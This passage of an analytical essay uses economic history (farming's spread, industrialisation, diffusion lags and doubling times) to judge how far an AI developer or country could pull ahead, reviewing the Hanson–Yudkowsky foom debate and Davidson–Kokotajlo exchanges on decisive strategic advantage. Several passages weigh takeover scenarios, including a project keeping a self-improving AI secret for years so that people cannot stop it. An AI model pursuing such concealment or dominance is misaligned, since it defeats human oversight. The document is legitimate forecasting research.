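| World's land ever under European control | 35 (1800) | 84 (1914) | no figure | ×2.4 | no figure |

Maddison warns that his figures before 1820 involve more conjecture than the later ones, so small differences between ratios mean little. The offshoots are also an imperfect stand-in because not everyone there has European ancestors, though Alfred Crosby's *Ecological Imperialism* puts the proportion at over 80% in North America north of Mexico and higher in Australia and New Zealand. A larger problem is that the table leaves out Latin America, where many people have Spanish or Portuguese ancestors. Adding everyone in Latin America, which is certainly too many, brings the total to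 20.5% of the world's population in 2001, or about 1.5 times Western Europe's share in 1700. That ratio is still well below Hanson's limit of 2.5. The number of people with at least one Western European ancestor is surely larger, but nobody knows by how much.

### Why output gives a different answer

Counting descendants misses most of what industry gave its pioneers. Between 1700 and 2001, the share of the world's people living in Western Europe and its offshoots fell, but these regions' share of world output doubled. Descendants are a reasonable measure of success in a farming economy, because better harvests mostly went into feeding more people. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving) notes that this pattern has reversed in the past century or so. People in most of the world now have fewer children, and more of them live well. One reader told Hanson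 that the relevant inequalities were of power, not genetic success.

Income per head shows this most clearly. According to the OECD's *The World Economy*, which summarizes Maddison's work, Western European incomes were more than twice those in the rest of the world in 1820. By 1913, incomes in Western Europe and its offshoots, such as the United States, were more than six times those in the rest of the world. The early industrializers' lead over the countries that industrialized last has lasted much longer than their lead over South Korea. Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* estimates that Britain was about 5 times as rich per head as Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as rich today.

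Shares of world output are more sensitive to the end date. Britain's and Western Europe's shares rose until the late nineteenth century and then fell. The Globalist's *Global Balance Sheet* attributes the decline in Western Europe's share after 1913 largely to slow population growth, so the decline does not mean that Europeans became poorer. Other countries were also catching up. Bénétrix et al. found that less industrialized countries tended to have faster growth in manufacturing per head between 1920 and 1990. Maddison's *The West and the Rest in the World Economy* (2008) describes a steady rise in Asia's share of world income. A table ending today would therefore show a smaller Western gain than one ending in 2001.

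Britain made its largest gain and had its fastest decline in manufacturing. A table in Macmillan's textbook *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* puts Britain's share of the world's manufacturing output at 1.9% in 1750 and 22.9% in 1880, a twelvefold rise in 130 years. By 1900 its share had fallen to 18.5%. Fordham University's Modern History Sourcebook puts Britain at 14.0% of industrial production in 1913, behind Germany at 17.7%. The share for Europe as a whole rose 2.7-fold, from 23.2% in 1750 to 62.0% in 1900.

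### Territory

Control of land is the closest available measure of power. Philip Hoffman, in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, reports that Europeans controlled 84% of the world's land in 1914, though Europe covers only 8% of it. He attributes the conquests mainly to guns, fortifications, armed ships and the organization needed to use them.

Much of this expansion came before industry. In 1800, when British industry was young and the rest of Europe had hardly any, Europeans already controlled 35% of the world's land by the usual estimate. Hoffman recalculated the share as 36% to 51%, depending on how much of the territory Europeans claimed in the Americas and Russian Asia they actually controlled. Europe's share had therefore grown at least fourfold before industry spread, and it grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4 afterwards. Industry helped with the later conquests by supplying steam-powered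 gunboats and repeating rifles, but it can't account for all 84%.

The figures also count former colonies such as the United States, so they could not fall when a colony became independent. A count of land that Europeans still ruled would have fallen sharply by the mid-1960s. As with manufacturing, the gain was very large for a few generations and then shrank, too late to help the people who lived under colonial rule during those generations.

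### Testing Hanson's reasons

The argument about generations works well when gains are counted in descendants. With a generation of 25 years, the economy took about 9,000 generations to double under foraging and about 36 under farming, but it takes less than one under industry. A group that raises 5% more surviving children than its neighbours grows nearly sixfold relative to them in 36 generations, but only by 5% in one. But factories, armies and fortunes can grow much faster than families, which is one reason output and territory moved so differently from population. Hanson acknowledged that the argument about generations was sensitive to changes in generation times. People can copy a computer program in minutes, so even if the economy doubled every week, they could make a great many copies during each doubling.

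The argument about sharing knowledge fits industry better than farming. British machines reached other countries quickly, despite laws against exporting them. Foragers in Europe could have learned to farm from the newcomers, and sometimes did, but learning contributed very little to the spread of farming, and most of the foragers' ancestry disappeared. A method that can be shared may not be shared in time, and people who learn it may still lose their land.

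A reader of Hanson's second post doubted that AI would spread as easily as farming and industry did. Crops and machines are hard to hide, but a developer can keep its code on its own server, where rivals cannot inspect it. The reader exaggerated how easy industry was to copy, since French spinners had blueprints and still lagged for decades. But the objection weakens Hanson's argument, which assumes that each transition makes knowledge easier to share than the last. The reader also pointed out that people who lost work to machines could move to other parts of the economy, while people who lose work to AI might have few other jobs to move to.

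Maddison's figures contradict Hanson's claim about Britain and Western Europe for the period up to 1870, but support it by 2001. Britain's share of Western Europe's output roughly doubled, from 13% in 1700 to 27% in 1870. Western Europe's share of world output grew only 1.5-fold over the same period, or 1.9-fold with the offshoots included. Britain therefore gained at least as much on its neighbours as the West gained on everyone else. In 1870, British income per head was 63% above the Western European average. By 2001 it was only 5% above, and Britain's share of the region's output had fallen back to 16%.

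Trade did not reliably protect those who industrialized later, either. India and Britain traded heavily throughout the nineteenth century, yet South Asia's share of world manufacturing fell from 24.5% in 1750 to 1.7% in 1900. India's population still grew, whereas Native Americans, who had almost no contact with Europe before 1492, lost most of theirs. Interdependence may therefore make leading regions less likely to replace other populations, but it does not stop them from taking those populations' markets.

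### How much a few transitions can support

There is good evidence that first movers gained fewer descendants from industry than from farming, but it is much less clear that they gained less output or power. Farming families from Anatolia came to supply most of Europe's ancestry. Western Europe and its offshoots came to produce over half of the world's output, and Europeans took control of most of the world's land. The industrial gain still looks smaller when measured by how many times the first movers' share multiplied, but this is partly because Western Europe already had a large share of world output. A region with 22% of world output can increase its share at most about 4.5-fold, whereas one with 1% could increase it 100-fold.

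Even a consistent decline would be weak evidence. If the gains were in random order, four transitions would still show a steady decline one time in 24, and three would do so one time in six. Without the transitions before farming, only two are left, and they would show a decline half the time. Anyone who can also choose the measure, the group and the end date after seeing the data has a good chance of finding a decline.

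It is also unclear whether an AI developer most resembles a single firm, a country or a whole region. No cotton manufacturer came to rule a country, which supports Hanson's doubts that an AI built in a basement could take over the world. But Britain briefly made more than a fifth of the world's manufactures, and Europe as a whole made a much larger share.

*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same history. According to the essay, Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. The essay argues that if the growth rate itself then kept rising, a country with over half of world output could keep pulling ahead, though it probably could not stop others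 from copying its technology.

An eightfold rise from 25% would exceed 100%, so the calculation presumably multiplies the ratio of American output to everyone else's by eight. That raises the ratio from 1:3 to 8:3, giving the United States a 73% share. But in Maddison's table, Britain's share rises eightfold only over the whole period from 1500 to 1870, and steam engines and cotton mills played no part in growth before 1700. From 1700 to 1870, Britain's share rose about threefold. The same method then gives the United States just over 50%, which is barely enough for the essay's argument to apply.

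## The time a transition takes to spread, measured in doubling times

Britain's share of world output roughly tripled between 1700 and 1870, while most other countries had not yet begun to industrialize. How far a leader pulls ahead depends on how long the others take to start and how fast the leader grows in the meantime. During a ten-year head start, the leader's output grows by about 15% if it doubles every 50 years, and by a factor of about a thousand if it doubles every year.

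### The lag ratio and the leader's gain

The lag ratio is L/T, where L is the diffusion lag and T is the doubling time of the new growth mode. Suppose two economies both double every T_old years. The leader switches to a mode that doubles every T_new years, and the follower makes the same switch L years later. During those L years the leader grows by a factor of 2^(L/T_new) and the follower by 2^(L/T_old). Dividing one by the other gives

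leader's relative gain = 2^(L/T_new − L/T_old)

After that both grow at the same rate, so their relative sizes stop changing. When the old mode is very slow, the leader's gain over the other economy is roughly 2 to the power of the lag ratio. With a ratio of 0.2 the leader gains about 15%, and the two economies go through the transition almost together. With a ratio of 5 it gains a factor of 32 and may dominate before the other has begun. Dominating the world also depends on the leader's initial size. An economy with a quarter of world output needs a threefold gain to equal everyone else combined, while one with 1% needs a 99-fold gain, or between six and seven doublings.

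*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença 2026) uses the same formula with different symbols. If AI adds B to the yearly growth rate and a poor country gets this boost D years late, its income ends up lower by a factor of e^(BD) than it would have been without the delay. In the paper's central scenario, growth in the leading economies rises from 2% to 18% a year and the lag is ten years, so the factor is e^1.6, or 4.95. At 18% a year, output doubles in just under four years, so the lag ratio is about 2.6.

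His version also shows that a gradual switch produces the same final gap as a sudden one. In the model, the leader's growth speeds up over 15 years, and the follower takes the same path ten years later. At any moment, the gap is the extra growth from the last ten years of the leader's path, which the follower has not had yet. The gap therefore widens until year 25, when the follower completes the change.

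The assumption that the two economies then grow alike can be wrong in either direction. South Korea grew much faster than the United States once it started to industrialize, so part of the American lead was temporary. But Rasmus Andersen, commenting on a draft of the essay that accompanies the model, objected that many countries never completed the earlier transitions. The essay, *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth after AI*, concedes that its assumption is probably too optimistic. For a country like Mali, the formula would understate the gap.

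### Ratios for farming and industry

People were farming at Boncuklu in central Anatolia by 10,100 years ago, and cereals reached Britain about 6,000 years ago, a lag of 4,100 years. With Hanson's doubling time of about 900 years, the lag ratio is 4.6 and the predicted gain is about 23-fold. If we measure the lag from western Anatolia, where farming villages appeared about 9,000 years ago, the ratio is 3.3 and the predicted gain is tenfold.

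For industry, the number of doubling times depends heavily on which lag and which doubling time we use. In the table, we count the lag to a first cotton mill from Cromford in 1771, and the lag to sustained growth from 1783, Rostow's date for Britain. The second lag ends in 1833 for Belgium, about 1888 for Japan and 1978 for China. British output grew by about 2% a year in the nineteenth century, a rate that doubles output in 35 years. World output doubled in 15 years at its fastest. To calculate the gains, we assume that output in follower countries still doubled every 900 years during the lag.

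| Follower and event | Lag (years) | Ratio, Britain's doubling time | Gain | Ratio, world's doubling time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium, first mill | 28 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Belgium, sustained growth | 50 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 3.3 | 9.7 |
| Japan, first mill | 96 | 2.7 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 78 |
| Japan, sustained growth | 105 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 7.0 | 118 |
| China, first mill | 119 | 3.4 | 9.6 | 7.9 | 223 |
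| China, sustained growth | 195 | 5.6 | 41 | 13 | about 7,000 |

The last column doesn't show how much Britain gained, because Britain's output never doubled every 15 years. World output did so only in the mid-twentieth century, partly because late starters were catching up. Britain's own doubling time is a better choice, but the resulting gains still look too large. The formula predicts that Britain would gain a factor of 6.6 between 1771 and 1870 relative to a country that had not begun industrializing, which is about twice the actual rise in Britain's share of world output.

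Most of the discrepancy comes from the old growth rate. Hanson puts the doubling time of world output in 1750 at around a century, far below the 900-year average for farming. If followers' output doubled every 100 years before they industrialized, the predicted gain falls to 3.6. That is close to the actual gain, although the recorded rise in Britain's share began in 1700, before there were any cotton mills.

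The ratios also match the political outcome. Kokotajlo (2019) notes that the Industrial Revolution concentrated power in a few leading nations, but that there were always several, which kept each other in check. Belgium's ratios are 0.8 and 1.4 when calculated with Britain's doubling time, so Britain had little time to outgrow its nearest neighbours. For Japan and China, the lag was about three doublings or more.

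### Why land limited the gain from farming

Farmers with empty land ahead of them could double in number in about 22 years. At that rate, the formula allows 186 doublings in the 4,100 years farming took to spread from Anatolia to Britain, but that much growth was impossible because each farming region filled up. If land could support 20 times as many farmers as foragers, as LaPolice and colleagues assumed, a new settlement area needed only between four and five doublings to reach its limit. That would take a century or two, even allowing for slower growth near the end.

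After that, a region could grow only by finding better crops, tools or ways to water its fields, because each extra worker on the same fields added less food. A farming region's gain over a region of foragers was therefore limited to about the ratio of farming to foraging population densities, however long the foragers took to start farming. That ratio might have been 20, or nearer 5 if the estimate by Tsoupas and colleagues reflects actual numbers of people.

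Some archaeological evidence fits this. Ben Garfinkel's essay *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* discusses studies that infer past population from the number of dated remains in a region. Most show a sharp rise, often attributed to the start of intensive farming, and in many the population then stays flat or falls. These data are poor, because people who change how they live also change how much they leave behind. Garfinkel gives about a one-in-three chance that the studies provide almost no information about long-run growth.

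Farmers had to move to keep multiplying, so their largest gains came from settling land where others had lived. Most of Britain's first farmers descended from Anatolians, so in this case the lag ratio compares two places more than two peoples. Industry made growth less dependent on land. *Explosive growth from substitution* argues that the takeoff of the Industrial Revolution plausibly came from technologies that let people produce with less land, as coal did when it replaced firewood. An AI-driven economy might also have limits. If energy or materials ran short, the leader would stop pulling ahead even if nobody else had started.

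### Does the lag shrink when growth speeds up?

Hanson's argument in *Outside View of Singularity* assumes that first movers keep their advantage for "some fixed ratio of a doubling time". If so, faster growth does not help the leader, because the others also start sooner. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* defines a soft takeoff as roughly the Industrial Revolution made 10 to 100 times faster. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take over the world.) At that speed, Japan's 96-year wait for a cotton mill would shrink to between one and ten years, and Britain's 35-year doubling time to between four months and three and a half years. The wait would still be 2.7 doubling times.

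The two historical cases seem to support this, because the lags differed by roughly as much as the doubling times did. Farming's doubling time was about 26 times as long as industrial Britain's. Farming's lag from Anatolia to Britain was 43 times as long as industry's lag from Britain to Japan's first mill, and 21 times as long as industry's lag from Britain to sustained growth in China.

However, the result depends on which places we compare. Foragers in the Rhine–Meuse wetlands, within a few days' walk of farmers, took 1.4 doubling times to start farming and 2.8 to rely on it. Belgium took 0.8 doubling times to start industrializing and 1.4 to rely on industry, about half as many. The United States had a working mill after 19 years, or half a doubling time, though it is farther from Britain than Anatolia is. These comparisons suggest that industry spread in fewer doubling times than farming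 did.

The world's doubling time also poses a problem because it depends partly on the lag. World output under farming grew largely because farming spread to new land. If farming had spread more slowly, world output would also have taken longer to double, so the ratio of lag to doubling time would have changed less than the lag itself. World figures will therefore tend to make the ratio look constant even if no underlying cause keeps it so.

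Technologies of the past century are a more useful test, since there are many of them. The adoption lags that Comin and Hobijn measured shortened at about the same pace before and after 1950, while the doubling time of world output rose from 15 years to more than 20, so the lags were not simply following the doubling time. Cheaper communication and travel are more likely causes. But the gap in how intensively countries used technologies widened over the same period, and a technology's arrival alone does not start a new growth mode.

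In the wave-of-advance model, the speed of the front rises at most with the square root of the farmers' growth rate. If farmers at the frontier had multiplied four times as fast, the front would have moved at most twice as fast. The lag would have fallen by at most half while the doubling time fell to a quarter, so the lag ratio would have at least doubled. When a transition spreads by migration, faster growth therefore shortens the lag but still favours the leader, who goes through more doublings before the transition reaches others.

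Latham-Proença's model gives the best argument for a fixed ratio. A firm buys a machine once it costs less than a worker doing the same task. If machine costs halve every h years, and the cost of machines relative to labour is R times less favourable in the poorer country, then

lag = h × log₂(R)

With R = 10 and costs halving every three years, the lag is ten years. If costs halved every six months, the lag would be 20 months. So the falling costs that speed up the leader would also let everyone else start sooner. R can be large for the reason Allen gave for the spinning jenny. In the accompanying essay's example, a robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000.

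This formula covers only the time until a machine becomes profitable. Latham-Proença points out that real lags also include installing machines, reorganizing firms around them and learning to use them intensively. Suppose these steps add a fixed three years. If costs halved every six months instead of every three years, the total lag would fall from 13 years to just under five, a less than threefold reduction even though costs would fall six times as fast.

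Several of these delays look hard to shorten. Electric motors took forty years to take over American factories, according to the essay. Its estimate is that power supplies, factories, logistics and regulation would take roughly a decade to catch up with software, even in the leading economies. Imam and Temple (2026), in *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, argue that whether AI helps poorer countries catch up depends less on their access to it than on their capacity. The World Bank likewise says long-term gains depend on infrastructure, skills, changes within organizations, regulation and social norms. AI itself might shorten some of these delays, for instance by giving a Nigerian chemical plant expertise that the plant cannot hire locally. The essay describes this as a reason for hope, but one that probably would not be enough.

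But slow construction would hold back the leader too. In Latham-Proença's model, a fully automated economy grows at

growth rate = (share of output invested) × (yearly output per dollar of machinery) − depreciation

His 18% comes from a scenario by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which the economy invests 56% of output, each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents a year, and 10% of machinery wears out each year. For output to double every month, each dollar of machinery would have to produce more than eight dollars a year even if the economy invested everything, which is impossible in an economy that needs years to build a power station. If slow construction delays the followers, it also lengthens the leader's doubling time, which keeps the ratio from becoming enormous.

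Politics and skills are different, because they can delay one country without slowing another. China had cotton mills by about 1890 but began rapid growth some 90 years later, for reasons that had little to do with how fast Britain was growing. A faster transition would most likely shorten lags, but proportionally less than it shortens the doubling time, so the lag ratio would rise. Two transitions are too few to establish this. Within industry alone, the ratio is 0.2 for France's first mill, which came seven years after Cromford, if we use Britain's doubling time. It is 13 for China's sustained growth if we use the world's doubling time. That gap is much wider than any difference between farming and industry. The countries that industrialized after Britain are also not independent cases, since Japan and China bought machines from the same Lancashire firms.

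### What different lags would mean for AI

This table applies the formula to AI and ignores growth in the old mode. Four months is a plausible lag between rival developers, and ten years is Latham-Proença's central figure for poorer countries. Monthly doubling is the slow end of the week-to-month range Hanson gave in 2008.

| Lag | Output doubles every month | Every year | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
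| 4 months | 16 | 1.26 | 1.06 |
| 2 years | about 17 million | 4 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | over 10³⁶ | about 1,000 | 5.7 |

An economy would run into physical limits long before it had doubled 120 times, so the largest numbers are not forecasts. They show that a lag that hardly matters at one growth rate can be decisive at another. With a four-month lead, the leader's output would be 6% higher than the follower's if output doubles every four years, and 16 times the follower's if it doubles every month. The table is based on steady growth after the switch. If growth kept accelerating, the leader would gain more.

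Under Hanson's assumption, only some combinations in the table could occur. Using Britain's doubling time, the lag ratios for Belgium, Japan and China range from 0.8 to 5.6. The same ratios would mean lags of 10 months to five and a half years if output doubled every year, and about three and a half weeks to five and a half months if it doubled every month. In both cases, the leader's gain would be between about 1.7 and 50. If the lag were instead two years whatever the growth rate, the gain would be 1.4 with four-year doublings and in the millions with monthly ones. Much of the disagreement about how unequal an AI transition would be is therefore about what sets the lag.

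The gain is much smaller if we assume slower growth. In Latham-Proença's model, if machines take over only half of the tasks that people still do, growth ends at 7.7% a year instead of 18%. A ten-year lag then sets a poor country back by a factor of about 1.8 instead of nearly 5. With 18% growth, a five-year lag sets it back by a factor of 2.2, and a 20-year lag by a factor of about 25.

### Local jumps that world totals hide

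Forecasters often judge how sudden past transitions were from world output or population, but these totals can rise smoothly even if growth jumps in one place. World growth is an average of growth in each region, weighted by the region's share of output:

world growth = (leader's share × leader's growth) + (others' share × others' growth)

Britain produced about 3% of world output in 1700. If its growth rate had jumped overnight from 0.7% to 2% a year while the rest of the world kept growing at 0.7%, world growth would have risen only to 0.74%, a change too small to detect in any surviving record. As other countries made the same jump over the next two centuries, world growth would have climbed gradually.

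Paul Christiano raised this possibility in the discussion of Garfinkel's essay. He favours a picture of continuous but noisy acceleration, and suggested that apparent breaks in world growth may occur when a small group has been growing faster than everyone else for some time and finally becomes large enough to affect the total. Garfinkel thinks the local start of industry counts against the view that growth accelerates simply because more people have more ideas. China had roughly 30 times as many people as Britain, but is usually thought to have made very little technological progress at the time. He also warns that world data from the transition would look messy under almost any theory, because industry spread so unevenly.

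Even so, slow spread cannot account for all of the smoothness, since growth within Britain also took more than a century to speed up.

If AI let a group that produced 0.1% of world output double its production every year, the group would reach 10% in about seven years. For most of that time, world growth would look nearly normal. Christiano's example is an automated part of the economy that doubles every one to two years. When it made up a tenth of output, it would be adding about five percentage points to yearly growth, and a year or two later about ten. He still thought a fast takeoff unlikely by his own definition, which depends on how quickly world output doubles. But a takeoff that is slow by that definition could still be abrupt in the country or company where it began.

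## Whether an AI lead would stay with one developer or country

A takeoff that begins in one company matters much less if rivals can repeat it within weeks. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued for about a month over whether rivals could do this. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects their posts and a live debate from 2011.

### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky expected a single AI to become far more capable than anything else in "weeks or hours", a jump he called "foom". His main reason was feedback. Human researchers improve their tools, but their brains stay the same. An AI that could rewrite its own code would use each improvement to find the next one. He compared this with a bond that pays m a year. An owner who spends the interest receives, over t years, a total of

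y = mt

If the owner reinvests it, the yearly gain depends on how much has already built up:

dy/dt = my

The solution, y = e^(mt), is exponential. Yudkowsky used such equations only to show that feedback changes the kind of curve. He did not think they could describe a real AI. He expected self-improvement either to fizzle out or to explode, because steady growth would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, had fizzled out after a few improvements.

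Yudkowsky had a separate argument for why the gains would stay in one place, based on how people wrote AI programs in 2008. Researchers used many different designs and rarely reused what another program had learned. Even two identical programs that each saw an apple for the first time would store the idea of an apple differently. An AI could therefore improve its own code much more easily than it could sell the improvement to a system with a different design. He reasoned that by the time AIs could understand and trade such improvements, they would be able to do AI research themselves, and the jump would already have started.

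Hanson's counterexample was Douglas Engelbart, whose team pioneered the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in the 1960s. He wanted the team to use its tools to build better tools, much as Yudkowsky's AI would. But the tools did not make the team dramatically more productive, and the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He expected AI developers to try many designs, settle on common standards and then share improvements, while anyone who worked alone would fall behind.

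He also listed conditions that affect how far the winner of a competition gets ahead. Leaks, shared standards and dependence on other firms' products narrow the gap. The gap widens if success depends on a few crucial design choices, or if each win makes the next one easier. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list, but put most weight on a condition he added, the speed at which a competitor can turn its output into new resources for itself.

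They also disagreed about how much room there was for quick improvement. Yudkowsky pointed out that the human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, so fairly small changes had produced enormous gains. He thought the brain's obvious flaws left room for many more. Hanson replied that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car. This is a good answer, because we can know that better designs exist without knowing much about how quickly anyone would find them.

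Hanson guessed that to take over the world, an insignificant AI would have to become more capable by over 20 orders of magnitude within about a week. Yudkowsky answered that he expected some years of slower progress first, and that his argument would still hold if the jump itself took two years. Hanson replied that people might then notice the AI after one year and have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought a project could keep its secret for two years, though with difficulty.

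In a later post, *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson added an argument from history. Dozens of influences on growth had come and gone over the past few million years, but the growth rate had jumped only three times, with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He argued that one new influence was therefore unlikely to cause another jump. He thought all three jumps had come mainly from better ways to share innovations, and called this useful but weak evidence. It is weaker now because ancient DNA from Europe contradicts his view in the 2011 debate that farming spread about equally through migration and copying.

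### What later AI systems suggest

Neither man foresaw today's AI very well. The obstacle to sharing that Yudkowsky described is mostly gone. Nearly all leading language models use versions of the transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers can also train a model on another model's written answers, even if the two have different designs, because both use ordinary text. And the best models need data centres that cost billions of dollars and are too big to hide in a basement.

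Developers have got most of their models' abilities from raw text, although Hanson had dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea that raw data and the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. He was closer to the truth when he said that an AI would have to inherit much of what people already know, since the text contains that knowledge.

The evidence so far favours Hanson on sharing, but it comes from years when people led most of the research. Yudkowsky's claim was about what happens once AIs can do that research alone. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano later took over from Hanson in arguing for a gradual takeoff, though he still gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

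### Growth that favours the largest economy

Tom Davidson's 2025 essay for Forethought reaches a similar worry without a secret project or a sudden jump. If machines could do both mental and physical work, a country could invest its output in more machine workers, who would produce more output to invest. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call this a return to increasing returns to scale. Doubling the workers and equipment would more than double output, because a larger workforce also has more new ideas. Growth would then be superexponential. Davidson illustrates it with

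Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k sets how strongly output speeds up growth. The growth rate at any moment is k times current output, so an economy that is twice as large also grows twice as fast. Suppose the leader starts at 1 and the follower at 0.5:

| kt | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2:1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3:1 |
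| 0.9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11:1 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 101:1 |

With ordinary exponential growth at equal rates, the ratio would stay at 2:1. Here the follower stays 1/k years behind the leader on the same curve, but each of the leader's doublings takes less time than the last, so the lag ratio keeps rising. The leader's output would be infinite at kt = 1, so the formula must fail before then. Davidson calls the essay speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth much.

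### Trade and self-sufficiency

The formula treats each country in isolation. Davidson says that when countries trade, the size of the whole trading group determines how fast its members grow. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country would therefore need to produce more than half of world output before it could outgrow the rest of the world. If the United States' share rose as Britain's did between 1700 and 1870, it would only just pass half. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

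But no country makes everything it needs. The most advanced chips require machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and an isolated United States would have to work out how to build those machines. Davidson replies that a break in trade might cut everyone's output to a third, which would leave the leader's share unchanged, and that rapid growth would soon make up the loss. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to leave in order to get better terms.

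But one side might lose a larger share of its output than the other. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output and the others have 40%. If the leader's output falls to a third and the others' only to a half, each side has 20% of the original total and the leader has lost its majority. An alliance could also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 can later outgrow the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold an alliance together and that a government could stop its own country from splitting.

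### Copying at human speed

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that others would copy the leader. Followers do not have to repeat all the research, because they can start from a finished product. When OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, it published a graph relating the model's performance to the computing power it used. Davidson thinks the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build.

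The leading country's companies would also want to sell their technology abroad. AI can supply designs and instructions, but most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. American companies would compete to show German workers how to build robots in German factories, and many of the new machines would be in Germany. Banning such sales would cost American companies revenue and might send their customers to Chinese rivals. Davidson concludes that a country or alliance with more than half of world output could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led alliance that extends its controls on AI chips to hold back authoritarian countries.

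Kokotajlo replied that people leak, spy and copy at human speed. If AI made research 100 times as fast, a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress. Foreign engineers who needed months to take apart a new product would be copying something obsolete. He also expected leaks and spying to decline, because once AIs did the research, no human employee would need to know the important secrets, and a human spy could not join a team of AIs in a data centre.

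Davidson agreed that spying would decline, but thought sales and publication spread more technology than spies do. He also argued that AI should speed up copying as much as invention if both sides have similar systems. How quickly followers can copy therefore depends on which AI they can get. If several American companies sold access to nearly the best models, German engineers could use one of them to copy new products. Davidson accepted that if a single company kept its best model for itself, a six-month gap might be too large to close in time.

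The two also disagreed about how much a country would gain from hosting foreign factories. Kokotajlo pointed out that Europeans had built railways and factories in their colonies and still pulled ahead of them. Davidson answered that the German government could tax such factories. This differs from most colonies, whose people had no control over taxation, but it helps only if the German government stays strong enough to collect the taxes.

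Whether a follower can catch up depends on its resources as well as how far behind it is. Kokotajlo began to describe how Israel might pull ahead with 5% of the world's computing power, then withdrew the example because the United States, with more than ten times as much, would probably catch up quickly.

### Could a single company do it?

Davidson considers this possible but unlikely. A company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital, which he values at about $400 trillion. If it began with $1 trillion of its own machinery and had nine months before a rival caught up, the machinery would have to double every month, reaching $512 trillion. Davidson estimated that machinery would at first double about once a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only about $1.7 trillion in nine months. He later added that faster doubling was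 more plausible if AI software had already improved enormously. Even then, governments would have to let a company build industrial power that it could turn to military use.

A country or company might also try to make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, such as the Sun's energy, less than a billionth of which reaches the Earth. But a country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of those resources, which would preserve its share without increasing it.

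### How far behind rivals are now

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were about four months behind the best models, compared with about a year in its 2024 estimate. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Epoch AI also reported early in 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

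These lags are far shorter than the average of about 40 years for the technologies that Comin, Hobijn and Fink studied. But they measure only how soon another developer matches the leader's test scores. A model can match those scores and still be less useful than the leader's, especially if its developer prepared it for that kind of test.

They also leave out unreleased models. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached a gold-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and said it did not plan to release a model that good at mathematics for several months. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and a rival matches it four months after the release, the true lag is ten months, unless the rival also holds its models back. The months before release could matter most if the company uses the model to build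 its successor.

### How knowledge reaches rivals

The simplest way for AI knowledge to spread is through publication, much as Japan learned from foreign technical books. Japanese readers had to wait for translators to invent a vocabulary, whereas researchers anywhere can read a new AI paper the day it appears. But the leading companies now omit many important details of their best models from what they publish.

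When skilled people move, they take knowledge that the papers omit, as Slater and the Cockerills did. Former OpenAI employees founded its rival Anthropic in 2021. But Slater could rebuild Arkwright's machines with local carpenters and ironworkers, while an AI researcher who changes employers needs tens of thousands of chips. If Kokotajlo is right, people will also stop spreading knowledge this way as AIs take over the research.

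A developer can copy some of a rival model's abilities by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this. The method has no close historical parallel. A French spinner, for example, could learn very little about a British machine from the yarn it made. The method works only while the leader keeps selling access, and it mostly passes on abilities that the leader already has.

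Thieves can take much more. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Bauwens needed British workers to run his smuggled spinning mule, whereas a stolen AI model is a file that works as well as the original on suitable chips. But the thief gets only one version, and may not learn how to build the next one.

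AI could also spread without foreign developers learning anything. If a leading company rented out its AI workers abroad and kept the methods and the profits, this would look more like the migration of farmers into Europe. The new way of producing would arrive, but local people might gain little from it.

### Chips and computing power

Chips are harder to copy than ideas. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Britain once banned exports of textile machinery, but foreign mechanics could build the machines themselves. The chip controls are easier to enforce because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML.

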